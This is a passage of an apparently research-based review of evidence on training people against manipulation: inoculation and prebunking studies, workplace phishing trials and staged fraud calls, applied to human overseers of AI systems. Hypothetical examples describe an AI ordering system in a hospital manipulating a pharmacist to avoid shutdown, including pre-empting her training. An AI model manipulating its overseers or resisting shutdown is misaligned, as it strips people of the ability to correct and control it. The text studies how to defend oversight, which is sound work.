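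Infographics may be less likely than games to make people suspicious of real posts. In a second experiment in the Go Viral! paper, some people played the game, some read a series of infographics and some played Tetris. The game players and the infographic readers both rated false posts as more manipulative than the Tetris players did, but only the game players became more suspicious of real posts. This comparison also uses average ratings, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham did not reanalyse the infographic results.

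### The reply from 33 experiments

In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) answered the criticism by applying the critics' own method, signal detection theory, to 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos helped participants tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious or more trusting overall. Simchon and colleagues call the improvement consistent, which describes its direction but not its size.

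In the newsletter article *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford reviews the dispute. He praises the new analysis for its open data, open code and preregistration, and reports that the trained participants' curve bows further than the untrained participants' along its whole length. His one reservation is that all 33 experiments come from the research group that promotes inoculation. If the group's test items share a flaw, such as false stories that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of its experiments won't correct it. The analysis nevertheless left him more inclined to believe that inoculation works. He also cites an independent 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues, which found that prominent interventions against misinformation increased scepticism. Its title refers to such interventions in general, so the study may be weak evidence about inoculation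 in particular.

Several differences could explain why the two analyses disagree. The 2023 paper covered a handful of experiments on two games, while the later one added videos and had far more data, so it could better detect a small improvement. The test items matter too. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that the same game made players more suspicious of one set of headlines but had no clear effect with another set that was easier to judge. In the video experiments, the manipulative posts used the trick from the lesson but weren't necessarily false, and the neutral posts were otherwise as similar to them as possible. A viewer who has learned to spot that trick will do better on such a test, which is a real improvement in discrimination. But the viewer may not do better with real news, where a false story may use no obvious trick and a true one may use several.

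*Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pooled 40 studies with 85,373 participants and found that inoculated people rated misleading content as less credible (d = 0.35) and were less willing to share it (d = 0.23). Both outcomes concern only misleading content, so they can't settle the dispute.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* separates discrimination ability (d′) from criterion (c), using data on individual participants from 30 experiments. Its results contradict those of Simchon and colleagues. Inoculation changed d′ by a negligible 0.002 and raised c by 0.10. After a shift of that size, an overseer who used to accept 80% of sound arguments and 40% of manipulative ones would accept about 77% and 36%.

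This evidence against inoculation is weaker than it first appears. Only 729 people in the main comparison had received an inoculation lesson, and the plausible range for the change in d′, from −0.13 to +0.14, includes a small benefit. The analysis also treated answers at the midpoint of a scale as missing and excluded participants who gave them. That rule may have removed many people from inoculation studies, which often use seven-point scales. Another signal detection analysis may eventually help to settle the matter. Its plan, *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), commits its researchers to measuring sensitivity and bias separately.

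The evidence so far suggests that inoculation makes people somewhat better at spotting the tricks it teaches, at least in material written to display them. Some lessons, especially games, probably also make people more suspicious of sound information.

The 30-experiment analysis also found that paying people for correct answers raised d′ by 0.20 and left the criterion almost unchanged. For the overseer in the example, that would mean accepting about 83% of sound arguments and 36% of manipulative ones. Apparently many participants could already judge better than they did but lacked a reason to try. Overseers presumably have that reason, so a lesson that works by making people pay attention might help them less than it helps volunteers in an online survey.

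### Spotting a trick and judging the truth

In most experiments on technique-based lessons, participants judge whether posts are manipulative, and many of the posts make no claim that can be checked. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the lessons also help people tell what is true. Its five online studies, with 7,286 participants, used headlines based on real news, both true and false, and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative.

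A video about emotional manipulation made people better at recognising it, as in earlier work, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Two of the co-authors, Beth Goldberg and Stephan Lewandowsky, had also helped write the original video study, so the result does not come only from rivals.

The finding makes sense because the researchers varied the headlines' emotional wording separately from their truth, so noticing the wording gave no clue about whether a story was true. If false news is more emotional than true news in everyday life, spotting emotional language would help a little, but it is a poor guide to any particular message. In the hospital case, the ordering system might warn in alarming terms that patients will go without insulin tonight, and be right. It might also describe its two dosing errors in calm, technical language and get the cause wrong. A pharmacist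 who has learned only to distrust emotional language would be suspicious of the accurate warning rather than the mistaken explanation.

Pennycook and colleagues got better results when they paired the video with an accuracy prompt, which draws attention to whether information is accurate. Together, the video and the prompt made people better at telling true from false, though neither did so alone. The improvement came from greater belief in true headlines. This kind of improvement is attractive for overseers because it reduces the rejection of sound warnings, an error that general suspicion makes worse. The result suggests that a lesson on manipulative techniques should also tell trainees to ask whether a claim is true and how they could check it. These participants were judging headlines, so it is unclear whether a prompt would still help someone in the middle of an argument.

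People may also fail to use what they have learned unless prompted. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* reports five preregistered studies of people's behavior in a simulated feed. Inoculation reduced their engagement with emotional posts only when the feed consisted entirely of invented posts relevant to the task of identifying manipulation. Asking people in a test whether a post is manipulative reminds them to look for manipulation, but neither a feed nor a system's report to its overseer includes that question.

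### Headlines do not argue back

Participants in these experiments also saw a higher proportion of manipulative messages than overseers are likely to see. About half of the posts in the video studies were manipulative, and 18 of the 21 items in the 2020 Bad News experiment were false, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. Most overseers will probably read months of accurate reports before they see a manipulative one, if they ever do, and they may grow more trusting as a result, as the players of the Llama 2 quiz did.

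A headline or one of McGuire's written attacks contains a single attempt to persuade, but an AI system in a conversation can follow one attempt with another. Suppose the ordering system tells the pharmacist that she must either leave it running or let the wards go without insulin. The false dichotomy video might help her see that she could also phone in the order, which a rating experiment would count as a complete success. In a conversation, the system could agree with her about the phone and then ask who will check the doses, which may be a fair question or the start of another attempt. Having refuted the first claim would not help her judge the new point.

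Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *AI Watchdog* that the evidence for prebunking comes mainly from static media, whereas in a conversation with an AI system, manipulative remarks are mixed with helpful ones and people have to act as they go along.

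## Phishing training at work: randomised trials against organisations' own records

Employees face a harder test than the volunteers in online experiments. A phishing email arrives among dozens of real ones, nobody asks whether it is manipulative, and the recipient mostly wants to clear the inbox. Employers can send harmless imitations and record who clicks, and several have let researchers turn this routine exercise into a randomised trial. The trials follow thousands of people who are doing their jobs and don't know they are in an experiment. On the whole, training helped little in these trials, while organisations' own records can show failure rates falling by half.

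Large employers commonly train staff in two ways. In annual awareness training, employees work through videos and quizzes on a range of threats, often because a regulator or an insurer expects it. In embedded phishing training, the employer sends simulated phishing emails throughout the year, each built around a lure, the story meant to get a click. Anyone who falls for one lands on a page that reveals the test and explains the warning signs. The theory is that people learn best just after a mistake, as they seemed to in the experiment with deceptive advertisements.

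### A trial with 19,789 hospital employees

The most detailed trial, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system, through eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing in 2023.

Each employee was randomly assigned to one of five groups for the whole study. Employees in four of the groups saw a lesson whenever they clicked the link in a simulated phishing email. The lesson was either a static page of tips or an interactive exercise with questions, and it was either generic or based on the email they had just clicked. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an error page that did not mention phishing. The hospital rotated ten emails, sending them in different orders to different parts of each group, so that a low click rate on an easily spotted email would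 not be mistaken for an effect of the training.

Averaged over the ten emails, the training groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, whose average failure rate was about 14%. That is one fewer click for every 59 emails. After adjustment for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, the odds of failing were 9.5% lower in the training groups. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, given the number of participants, but the benefit is small. The kind of lesson made little difference, since the average failure rates of the four training groups were within 0.3 percentage points of each other.

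The table shows seven of the ten lures. The last column is the simple average of the four training groups.

| Lure | Control group | Training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| New dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
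| New vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The choice of lure affected how many people were fooled far more than training did. Across all groups, 1.8% of recipients fell for the password email and 30.8% for the one about vacation policy. The vacation email also fooled four times as many people as the one about benefits enrolment, although both concern what staff get from their employer. An attacker who can choose the story can therefore gain much more than the defender gains by training.

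Avoiding one phishing email was also a poor predictor of avoiding the next. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth, including hundreds who clicked for the first time that month. A single test would have missed most of the employees who eventually clicked.

The annual course did no better, although the evidence is weaker. Every employee had to take it, so Ho and colleagues had no untrained group to use as a comparison. They compared people who had finished the course recently with people who had finished it long ago, because earlier studies suggested that its effect should fade within months. Each additional 30 days since the course multiplied the odds of clicking by 0.998, which was not a significant change. This is evidence against a benefit that starts large and then fades, but the comparison could not detect a lasting benefit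 shared by everyone.

### Lessons that people close

One reason for the small effect is that few people read the lesson. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. They finished 23% of their first lessons and 24% of later ones, so boredom with repeated lessons doesn't seem to be the cause. By contrast, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the material in one of the laboratory studies that had made this kind of training look promising.

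The few people who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than people who received the same kind of lesson but did not finish it. This figure is an odds ratio of 0.809, although Ho and colleagues sometimes describe it as a 19% lower likelihood. If 14% of people would otherwise click, 19% lower odds mean that 11.6% click, a relative reduction of about 17%.

Employees chose whether to finish their lessons, so the interactive lessons may not have caused the improvement among those who finished them. People who answer every question on a training page are probably more careful with email anyway. The researchers reply that employees who finished static lessons showed no improvement, which is hard to explain if careful people were simply more likely to finish. That is a fair point, but static lessons take less effort. Employees completed 33% of the generic static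 lessons and 16% of the generic interactive ones, so finishing an interactive lesson may be a stronger sign of a careful person. The interactive groups did no better than the static groups in the randomised comparison, which avoids this problem.

Each additional static lesson a person completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing a later phishing test. Only people who keep failing are offered several lessons, and although the analysis adjusts for past failures, it may not fully account for this.

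### Three more randomised trials

In an earlier trial, employees assigned to training clicked on simulated phishing emails more often than those who were not. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) studied 14,733 employees of a large company with businesses in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Each employee received eight simulated emails over 15 months. Half saw a training page if they fell for one, for instance by entering a password, and the other half did not. The half with the training page clicked 3,593 times, on about 6.1% of the emails, and the other half clicked 3,087 times, on about 5.2%.

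A questionnaire suggests a possible reason. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have mistaken the page for a filter that had stopped a real attack. However, only 151 of the 1,000 employees sent the questionnaire completed it, and there is no way to tell whether those who felt safe were the ones who clicked more.

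The same trial also tested a much simpler measure, a short banner above each simulated email warning that it looked suspicious. Employees who saw it clicked 1,427 times, almost two-thirds fewer than the 3,964 clicks in an equally large group without banners. A longer banner that listed the reasons for suspicion did about as well. The company put these banners only on its simulated emails, so some employees may have worked out that a banner meant a test. The result still suggests that a warning at the moment of decision can work better than a lesson some weeks earlier. An organisation could easily give overseers such a warning, for example by marking every message in which an AI system discusses its own restriction or shutdown. Those warnings would also appear above honest messages, and the trial didn't test that.

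Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, then tried to find out which part of embedded training produces its effect. A lesson teaches people about phishing, but it also reminds them that phishing exists and shows them that someone noticed their mistake. The researchers sent three simulated phishing emails within six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. After a failure, some saw the usual lesson at once, and some received a link to it the next morning. Others got only an email warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. Employees in the control group who failed never learned that they had. The table covers employees who had failed at least one test. In each cell, the first figure is for two emails and the second for all three.

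| Response to a failure | Clicked on the link | Entered login details |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0%, 15.0% | 23.6%, 7.9% |
| Lesson at once | 33.1%, 12.6% | 21.2%, 0.7% |
| Lesson the next morning | 31.5%, 5.5% | 13.7%, 0.0% |
| Warning email, no lesson | 26.5%, 6.6% | 14.0%, 1.5% |

The immediate lesson did not significantly reduce repeated clicking, but it reduced repeated entry of login details. Most of that difference came from people who fell for all three emails (10 of 127 in the control group and 1 of 151 in the lesson group). The warning email reduced both kinds of mistake, although it did not explain how to recognise phishing.

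Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder and not from the content. Interviews with 25 employees support this conclusion. Almost nobody had read the lesson, and one person who had fallen for all three emails could recite the rules for spotting phishing. But the warning email also threatened extra work and went to the employee's manager. The trial had no group that received a reminder alone, so fear of the manager may explain part of the effect.

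If the training acts as a reminder that soon wears off, that would also help explain why the two trials disagree. The 2022 trial spread its emails over more than a year, while the 2024 trial sent them within six weeks, so an employee might still have remembered the last mistake.

The company also promised some employees a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email. The promise had no detectable effect on how many emails they reported or how often they failed. One of them said they didn't think people needed a reward for doing the right thing.

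In both of these trials and at the hospital, employees who clicked could close the lesson unread. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested training that staff at an American financial technology firm had to complete before the simulated attack. One group of about 6,000 watched video lectures and took a quiz. Another group of the same size also practised on sample emails. A control group of 462 had not yet been trained. Each of the 12,511 people then received one simulated phishing email. In the trained groups, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% in the control group, and 9.7% reported the email, compared with 8.9%. Neither difference was significant, and adding practice to the lectures made no significant difference either.

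The title claims more than this trial can support. The trial is good evidence against a large effect but provides little evidence about a small one. Because the control group was so small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 percentage points fewer clicks to 3.5 points more, a range that includes a benefit as large as the hospital's 1.7 points.

The study is more informative about the emails themselves. The firm's security team rated each email's difficulty using a scale from NIST, the US standards agency. The rating depends on how many warning signs an email contains and how well its story fits the recipient's work. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. Two emails were rated hard despite having an unlikely story and plenty of warning signs, which is puzzling. But the hospital's results leave little doubt that the choice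 of email matters a great deal.

Training may have helped a little with the hard emails. Its effect was 9 to 10 percentage points more favourable on them than on the easy ones, where trained staff clicked more than the control group. Rozema and Davis call the overall interaction between training and difficulty non-significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Only 462 untrained people were divided among the three levels of difficulty, so the result justifies another trial but is not yet reliable.

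### How a record can improve when nobody learns

Organisations that track their own staff often report much better results. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) describes training at 20 companies in one European group. More than 1,300 employees received over 13,000 simulated phishing emails in 2024, and anyone who fell for one had to take a short course before going back to work. The failure rate dropped from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August and averaged 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

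The researchers conclude that training halved employees' susceptibility within six months. Training may well have contributed, since a compulsory course is a stronger treatment than a page people can close. But every employee took part, so we can't tell how far the rate would have fallen without the programme.

Vendors' figures have the same gap. KnowBe4, which sells security training and supplied the hospital's annual course, gives an average failure rate of 4.1% for organisations with continuing programmes. Tóth and colleagues use this as their benchmark and present a rate close to it as a sign of success. A low rate alone is weak evidence that training works, because it also depends on which emails the organisations sent and who received them.

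Failure rates can fall sharply just because of which emails an organisation sends. In the hospital's control group, which had no embedded lessons, 31.0% of people failed on an email about the vacation policy and 3.4% on one about their login account. A hospital that sent the first email in January and the second in June could report an 89% drop in failures even if nobody had learned anything. Rozema and Davis warn that an organisation can reach a target, such as a click rate of 2%, by sending easy lures. Managers may also do this unintentionally, because those who want to avoid upsetting staff will tend to choose milder stories.

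The European companies used 31 emails, with failure rates from 0% to 36%, and never sent anyone the same one twice. Some emails went to only one or two of the 30 groups of employees and others to more than 20, so the monthly figures depend partly on which emails went out when. Summer absences also help to explain the low point in August. Around a quarter of the staff were away in any given week of the summer, and many emails from those weeks went unread or waited until people came back.

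Changes in staff can also affect the rate. New employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but about 25% of the failures, so they were at least three times as likely to fail as their colleagues. Suppose new staff at a firm click on 12% of phishing emails and established staff click on 4%. Just after a hiring wave, when 30% of the staff are new, the overall rate is 6.4%. A year later, when only 5% are new, it is 4.4%. The rate has fallen by nearly a third because the newcomers have learned how the firm works, which they might have done without any phishing training.

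Tóth and colleagues take the newcomers' failures as proof that training must never stop. However, the newcomers did worse than everyone else even though they had just passed the course and test required for access to the companies' systems. A plausible reason is that they didn't yet know what a normal message from their new employer looked like. A newly appointed overseer could similarly not know how an AI system normally behaves, and a course on manipulation would not fix that.

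About 70% of the European employees who fell for one email never fell for another, which the study attributes to immediate feedback. In the 2022 trial by Lain and colleagues, 69% of those who clicked once never clicked again, although half of the participants had no lesson and those who had a lesson clicked more. Most people don't click often, so most of those who click once won't click again, whatever the employer does.

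### The people who click again

Some employees click repeatedly, and managers tend to single them out for extra training. In *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied them using records of 17 simulated campaigns at a large university between 2016 and 2020, with 19,341 employees. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not. The gap might exist because clicking and then seeing the lesson made people more careless, or only because some people are always more likely to click than others.

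The researchers tried to separate these explanations with two adjustments. The first compares employees with similar histories of clicking and reporting. The second allows for lasting differences between employees, using evidence such as whether they clicked on the first email they received. With both adjustments, a click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 7.1 percentage points; with only the second, it raised it by 1.4 points. Hydari and colleagues treat these as the upper and lower limits of the true effect. If the lower limit is right, 85% to 90% of the apparent effect comes from lasting differences between employees rather than from the previous click.

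The records suggest that clicking and then seeing a lesson did not, on average, make people safer the next time. Because everyone who clicked also saw a lesson, the records can't show whether the lesson itself did harm.

The pattern was strongest when the next email resembled the previous one. The researchers coded each email for five cues: authority, urgency, money, curiosity, and references to the university's internal affairs. They measured the similarity of two emails as the number of cues found in both divided by the number found in either. In the upper-limit estimate, a click on one email raised the chance of a click on the next by 4.1 percentage points when the emails had no cues in common and by 11.1 points when their cues were identical.

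A trainer would hope for the reverse, since a lesson about one email's tricks ought to help most against the same tricks. Hydari and colleagues suggest that familiar cues set off the same habit again. The result may also arise because people differ in what they fall for. Someone who tends to fall for emails about money will click on two of them for the same reason each time. Adjusting for how often people click in general would not remove these differences in what people fall for.

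The lesson's design also seemed to matter. The extra risk after a click almost disappeared when the page urged people to report suspicious emails and also used emotional framing or discussed mental shortcuts. But the designs were not assigned at random, and each came with a particular phishing email, so the emails may account for the difference. People who spent longer on the page were slightly more likely to click the next time, but the same caution applies.

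If susceptibility is largely a lasting trait, an organisation might gain as much from choosing its overseers carefully as from training them. But more than half of the staff in the hospital trial clicked on a phishing link within eight months, so people who can't be fooled by any message are probably rare. Someone who sees through messages about money might still give in to an appeal for help.

### Knowing and doing

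Enthusiasts and sceptics also disagree because they measure different things. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) pooled 69 studies of all kinds of cybersecurity training. The average effect on knowledge, attitudes and other likely predictors of behaviour was d = 1.02, which puts the average trained person ahead of about 85% of untrained people. The average effect on behaviour was d = 0.36 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.80).

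The interval includes zero but also a large benefit, so the pooled studies leave the size of the effect on behaviour very uncertain. Prümmer and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as a "clear inability" of current training to change behaviour. The studies do show that a course can greatly improve people's answers without a matching change in what they do. The prebunking videos similarly helped viewers more with recognising a trick than with deciding what to trust or share.

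The large workplace trials suggest that the true effect of ordinary phishing training is near the bottom of that range. By a standard conversion, the hospital's odds ratio of 0.905 corresponds to about d = 0.06. The halving of failures at the European companies would correspond to about d = 0.4 if training had caused all of it. The meta-analysis's search for studies ended in August 2023, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, so it missed the hospital trial, the test of warning emails and the trial at the financial technology firm.

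An older meta-analysis by Jan-Willem Bullée and Marianne Junger (2020) covered training against social engineering (tricking people into giving access, money or information). Koning and Bullee report that it combined 19 studies with 23,146 participants and found a medium average effect. Roughly one intervention in three had no effect or a harmful one. Interventions that demanded active participation, such as games, did better than static texts. Results varied so much that an organisation can't assume its own course will achieve the average effect.

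The Swiss interviews suggest that knowledge helps so little because employees aren't looking for phishing emails as they work. They knew what a phishing email looked like, but described working through piles of email and clicking on links to get their work done. This fits the earlier finding that people judged news better when they were paid for accuracy.

Phishing trials may therefore understate how much training could help an overseer who is considering a shutdown, because that decision is rare and important and the overseer will presumably give it full attention. An overseer who approves hundreds of routine requests a day is much more like an employee with a full inbox. More training may help that overseer less than reducing the number of requests or requiring a pause before the important ones.

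### The reply from defenders of training

Defenders of training can fairly object that the trials tested a half-hearted policy of offering lessons, not the effect of completing them. At the hospital, only people who clicked saw a lesson, and most of them closed it. The training groups' results therefore include many employees who had not yet seen a lesson, which understates the effect on those who read one. An organisation with a dozen overseers could make sure that each completes the training and discuss their mistakes with them individually. Ho and colleagues accept that live, tailored instruction might work much better, but they doubt that large employers could afford it.

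There is little evidence for this hope so far. At the financial technology firm, everyone in the trained groups finished the course, and the result was still not significant. In the 2024 trial by Lain and colleagues, employees who failed twice and then had to take the lesson did no better than others who had failed twice. But only about 20 people had to take it, so the comparison could have detected only a very large effect.

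Another objection is that few of the employees were untrained. The hospital's control group took the annual course like everyone else, and both companies studied by Lain and colleagues had run phishing exercises before the trials began. The trials therefore measure what one more lesson adds for people who have already heard the basic advice, not how they would behave if nobody had ever warned them about phishing. Hardly any overseers will have had training on manipulation by an AI system, so a first lesson may have an effect larger than a tenth.

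Even a small effect can be useful. Among the hospital's 19,789 employees, a reduction of 1.7 percentage points means about 340 fewer clicks each time an email goes to everyone. That saves the security team some work, but it doesn't keep out an attacker who needs only one password. The hospital's researchers would rather spend money on technical measures, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine website, because these protect people even after an email has fooled them. For overseers, a comparable safeguard would be to require a second person's agreement before anyone cancels a shutdown.

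Defenders' best argument is that training might be worthwhile even if it never reduced clicks, because a prompt report can protect everyone else who received the same email. In the 2022 trial, the company added a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Staff showed no sign of tiring of the button over 15 months. In the last five months they sent in 918 reports of real phishing. These led the company to 252 larger campaigns totalling 28,830 emails.

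Of the 7,191 reported emails that were not part of the exercise, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. Software sorted out most of them, so the IT department had to examine only about 1.5 a day. These false alarms are among the few signs in any of the trials of how employees treat genuine messages. The researchers did not record how often a lesson led someone to ignore a genuine email, so even the hospital's small improvement may reflect greater suspicion rather than better judgement.

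The hospital trial did not measure whether training increases reporting. At the financial technology firm, trained staff reported slightly more often than the control group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. At the university, people who had clicked and seen a lesson became about 0.8 percentage points more likely to report the next email. The company with the button found that employees who received thanks for a correct report went on to report more. That comparison is unfair, however, because everyone in the thanked group had made at least one correct report, while the other group included people who had made none.

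Speed also limits how much reporting can help. At the financial technology firm, the first report came before the first click for 9 of the 17 emails that were both reported and clicked. In those nine cases, the report typically came about half an hour earlier, which is enough time for software to delete the remaining copies but perhaps not for a busy security team to do so.

Reporting works because the same email reaches many people and only one of them has to notice the deception. When an AI system argues with a single overseer, nobody else can notice manipulation unless colleagues can read the conversation or the overseer passes it on.

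## Training against a live human manipulator: staged deceptions, fraud calls and counterintelligence courses

A manipulator on the telephone can hear a hesitation, offer reassurance and ask again, so a fraud call is closer than a phishing email to what an overseer would face in a conversation with an AI system. To test training against live manipulators, researchers have sent strangers to employees' offices and phoned fraud victims with invented offers. A person has to carry out each attempt, so most of these studies are small and their results are less certain than those of the big phishing trials. Counterintelligence services, which protect governments against foreign spies, have prepared people for such encounters for decades but have published little about whether the preparation works.

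### Strangers at the office door and on the phone

Two of the staged deceptions took place at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2015) describes the first, in which 31 people visited 118 employees in their offices and, following a script, asked them to hand over their keys. Half of the employees had already received a leaflet about social engineering and a small object to remind them of it. Among these employees, 37.0% handed over their keys, compared with 62.5% of the rest. Some visitors posed as figures of authority, which made no significant difference.

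A fall of 25 percentage points is much larger than the 1.7 points in the hospital phishing trial, although the starting rate of 62.5% also left far more room for improvement. More than a third of the warned employees still gave their keys to a stranger.

The second deception copied a common fraud in which a caller claims to be from technical support. Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (2016), had four students phone 48 of the university's researchers, from doctoral candidates to associate professors. The caller said that the person's computer was sending out spam, that this was nothing to be ashamed of, and that three other people had already had the problem fixed that morning. The caller then gave them a link to an unfamiliar website and asked them to download and run a program.

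Some departments had received a leaflet about scams one week earlier and others two weeks earlier. The leaflet came with a card holder printed with "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents." The caller's website asked for a number from the back of the employee's card, so anyone who kept the card in its holder had to handle the holder with the warning on it to obey the caller.

Among people with no warning, 12 of 26 ran the program, compared with 1 of 11 a week after the warning and 6 of 11 two weeks after it. Bullée and colleagues conclude that such campaigns help only in the short term, but the groups are too small to give this much support. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the one-week group against either of the others, so the whole pattern could be chance.

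The grouping is also a problem. The researchers randomly chose which departments would get the leaflet, but then counted people as warned only if they remembered it. They had planned to warn two-thirds of the staff, yet more than half of the 48 ended up in the unwarned group, so some of those had probably received the leaflet and ignored it. People who remember a security leaflet may be more careful to begin with, which would make the warning look more effective than it was in both warned groups. Despite this possible bias, more than half of the 11 people in the two-week group did what the caller asked. All 11 remembered the campaign, so people can evidently know they have been warned without thinking of the warning during a call.

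In *Psychological manipulation*, a CREST summary for practitioners, Bullée says that one round of training is not enough and that repeating the same message does not work either.

A warning can also be too vague about when the attempt will come. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson told 186 people at a university that they would receive a scam call sometime in the next three months, then phoned each of them with one of 27 scripts. A large fraction still fell for the scam. Because everyone was warned, the study can't show how much worse people would have done without the warning. Still, the participants were in much the same position as an overseer who knows that a system might one day try manipulation but doesn't know when.

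The callers in these studies worked from scripts, so the studies tested the effects of a friendly voice and social pressure, but not the effect of a manipulator changing the story each time the target objected.

### Calling people who had been cheated before

Susanne Scheibe and colleagues tested the method on people who had all lost money to telemarketing fraud. The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* summarises their 2014 field experiment. According to *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* (Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues, 2020), Scheibe's team found the participants through the US Postal Inspection Service and a commercial company and did not ask for their consent, so the participants had no reason to expect a test.

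Elderly volunteers from a fraud-prevention call centre first phoned participants to talk about scams. They told some about the scam that the researchers were going to stage, and others about a different one. A control group did not get this call. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant phoned participants with the mock scam, telling them that they qualified for a federal stimulus grant and that a company would charge $279 to help them apply. They only had to accept a package containing information and an invoice, and did not have to pay on the spot. The researchers sorted the answers into clear acceptance, sceptical acceptance, hesitant refusal and clear refusal.

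Both warnings reduced clear acceptance. The warning about the same scam also increased clear refusals, but it worked only at two weeks, not at four. The warning about a different scam still had an effect at four weeks, though it mostly moved people to sceptical acceptance, meaning they voiced doubts but took the package anyway.

Surprisingly, the less relevant warning lasted longer. Perhaps people who heard about the grant scam remembered its details and had little to rely on once those faded, while people who heard about another scam had to draw a more general lesson. *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), written by a committee that the US Federal Trade Commission convened, similarly suggests that people may remember the gist of a warning for longer than its specifics, though it describes the evidence for this as limited. McGuire's experiments also found that protection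 against unfamiliar arguments held up after a delay, but two studies with such different materials are not enough to establish a general rule.

Sceptical acceptance is a worrying outcome for overseers. If a pharmacist tells the ordering system that she doesn't believe its story but still leaves it running until the morning, she has made the same decision as if she had believed it.

Research on phone fraud may also overstate how well people can protect themselves in a conversation they can't avoid. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), which staged calls from a fictitious government agency, counted people who never answered the phone separately from those who answered and questioned the caller. Not answering is a good defence against a swindler, but an overseer often has to question a system to find out what went wrong.

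### What a live manipulator does to a warning

In interviews described in the FTC committee's review, people who had paid fraudsters with gift cards said they had seen the warning signs in the shop, but the fraudsters had coached them to ignore these. A manipulator who knows what the training covers can counter it in advance. For example, the ordering system could tell the pharmacist, "Your course will have taught you to distrust me when I mention patients, and normally that would be right."

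Friendliness can have the same effect without any coaching. In a 2017 experiment by Marianne Junger and colleagues, a pleasant researcher in a shopping area asked passers-by to fill in a questionnaire that requested their bank account number. Some were given a version with a warning at the top of every page never to share such information, but they were not significantly less likely to write the number down. Many people went along with the polite researcher in front of them despite the warning.

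The committee also reads the work of Daiku and colleagues as evidence that people in a heightened emotional state find it harder to recall an earlier warning and think it through. Fraudsters deliberately create that state, for example by claiming that a grandchild is in trouble or that an offer is about to expire. An overseer deciding whether to shut down a system during an incident may already be in that state before the system writes anything.

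People under these pressures may find a plan easier to use than a fact. In a 2003 study by AARP, the American organisation for older people, participants who had worked out their own way of ending a telemarketing call responded less to a later staged solicitation. Asking people to picture a robber in a black ski mask whenever the phone rang had no such benefit. The pharmacist might likewise gain more from deciding beforehand what she will say and whom she will phone than from a vivid account of what manipulative systems could do. Although Foster found that many students could not think up a defence when asked, a way of ending a call may be easier to devise, because it takes only a sentence or two and doesn't require winning the argument.

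### Fraud education

Staged calls record what people do, but they rarely include an honest caller, so they can't show whether a warning also makes people turn down good offers. Experiments that mix honest and fraudulent offers can show this. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) tested 1,976 American adults from a nationally representative panel in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, a working paper later published in a journal in 2022.

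One group watched a three-minute video and another read the same material. The lesson covered five investment fraud techniques: promising huge returns, posing as an expert, claiming that many similar people have already invested, creating urgency, and giving small gifts so that the target feels obliged. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 10, their willingness to invest in two fraudulent investments adapted from real solicitations and a genuine one from a large brokerage firm. They also estimated what would happen to their money.

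| | No lesson | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to invest, fraudulent offers | 5.41 | 3.03 | 3.21 |
| Willingness to invest, genuine offer | 5.14 | 4.51 | 4.80 |
| Expected chance of a loss, fraudulent offers | 28.8% | 55.7% | 54.6% |
| Expected chance of a loss, genuine offer | 32.4% | 36.4% | 35.5% |

People who had no lesson slightly preferred the frauds, while those who had one clearly preferred the genuine offer. The lesson reduced interest in the genuine offer much less than it reduced interest in the frauds, which looks like better judgement plus a little extra suspicion. The usual reservation about inoculation studies applies, because the fraudulent offers used the techniques that the lesson had just named. The first test also included only one genuine offer. After six months, the benefit remained only among people who had received a reminder halfway through.

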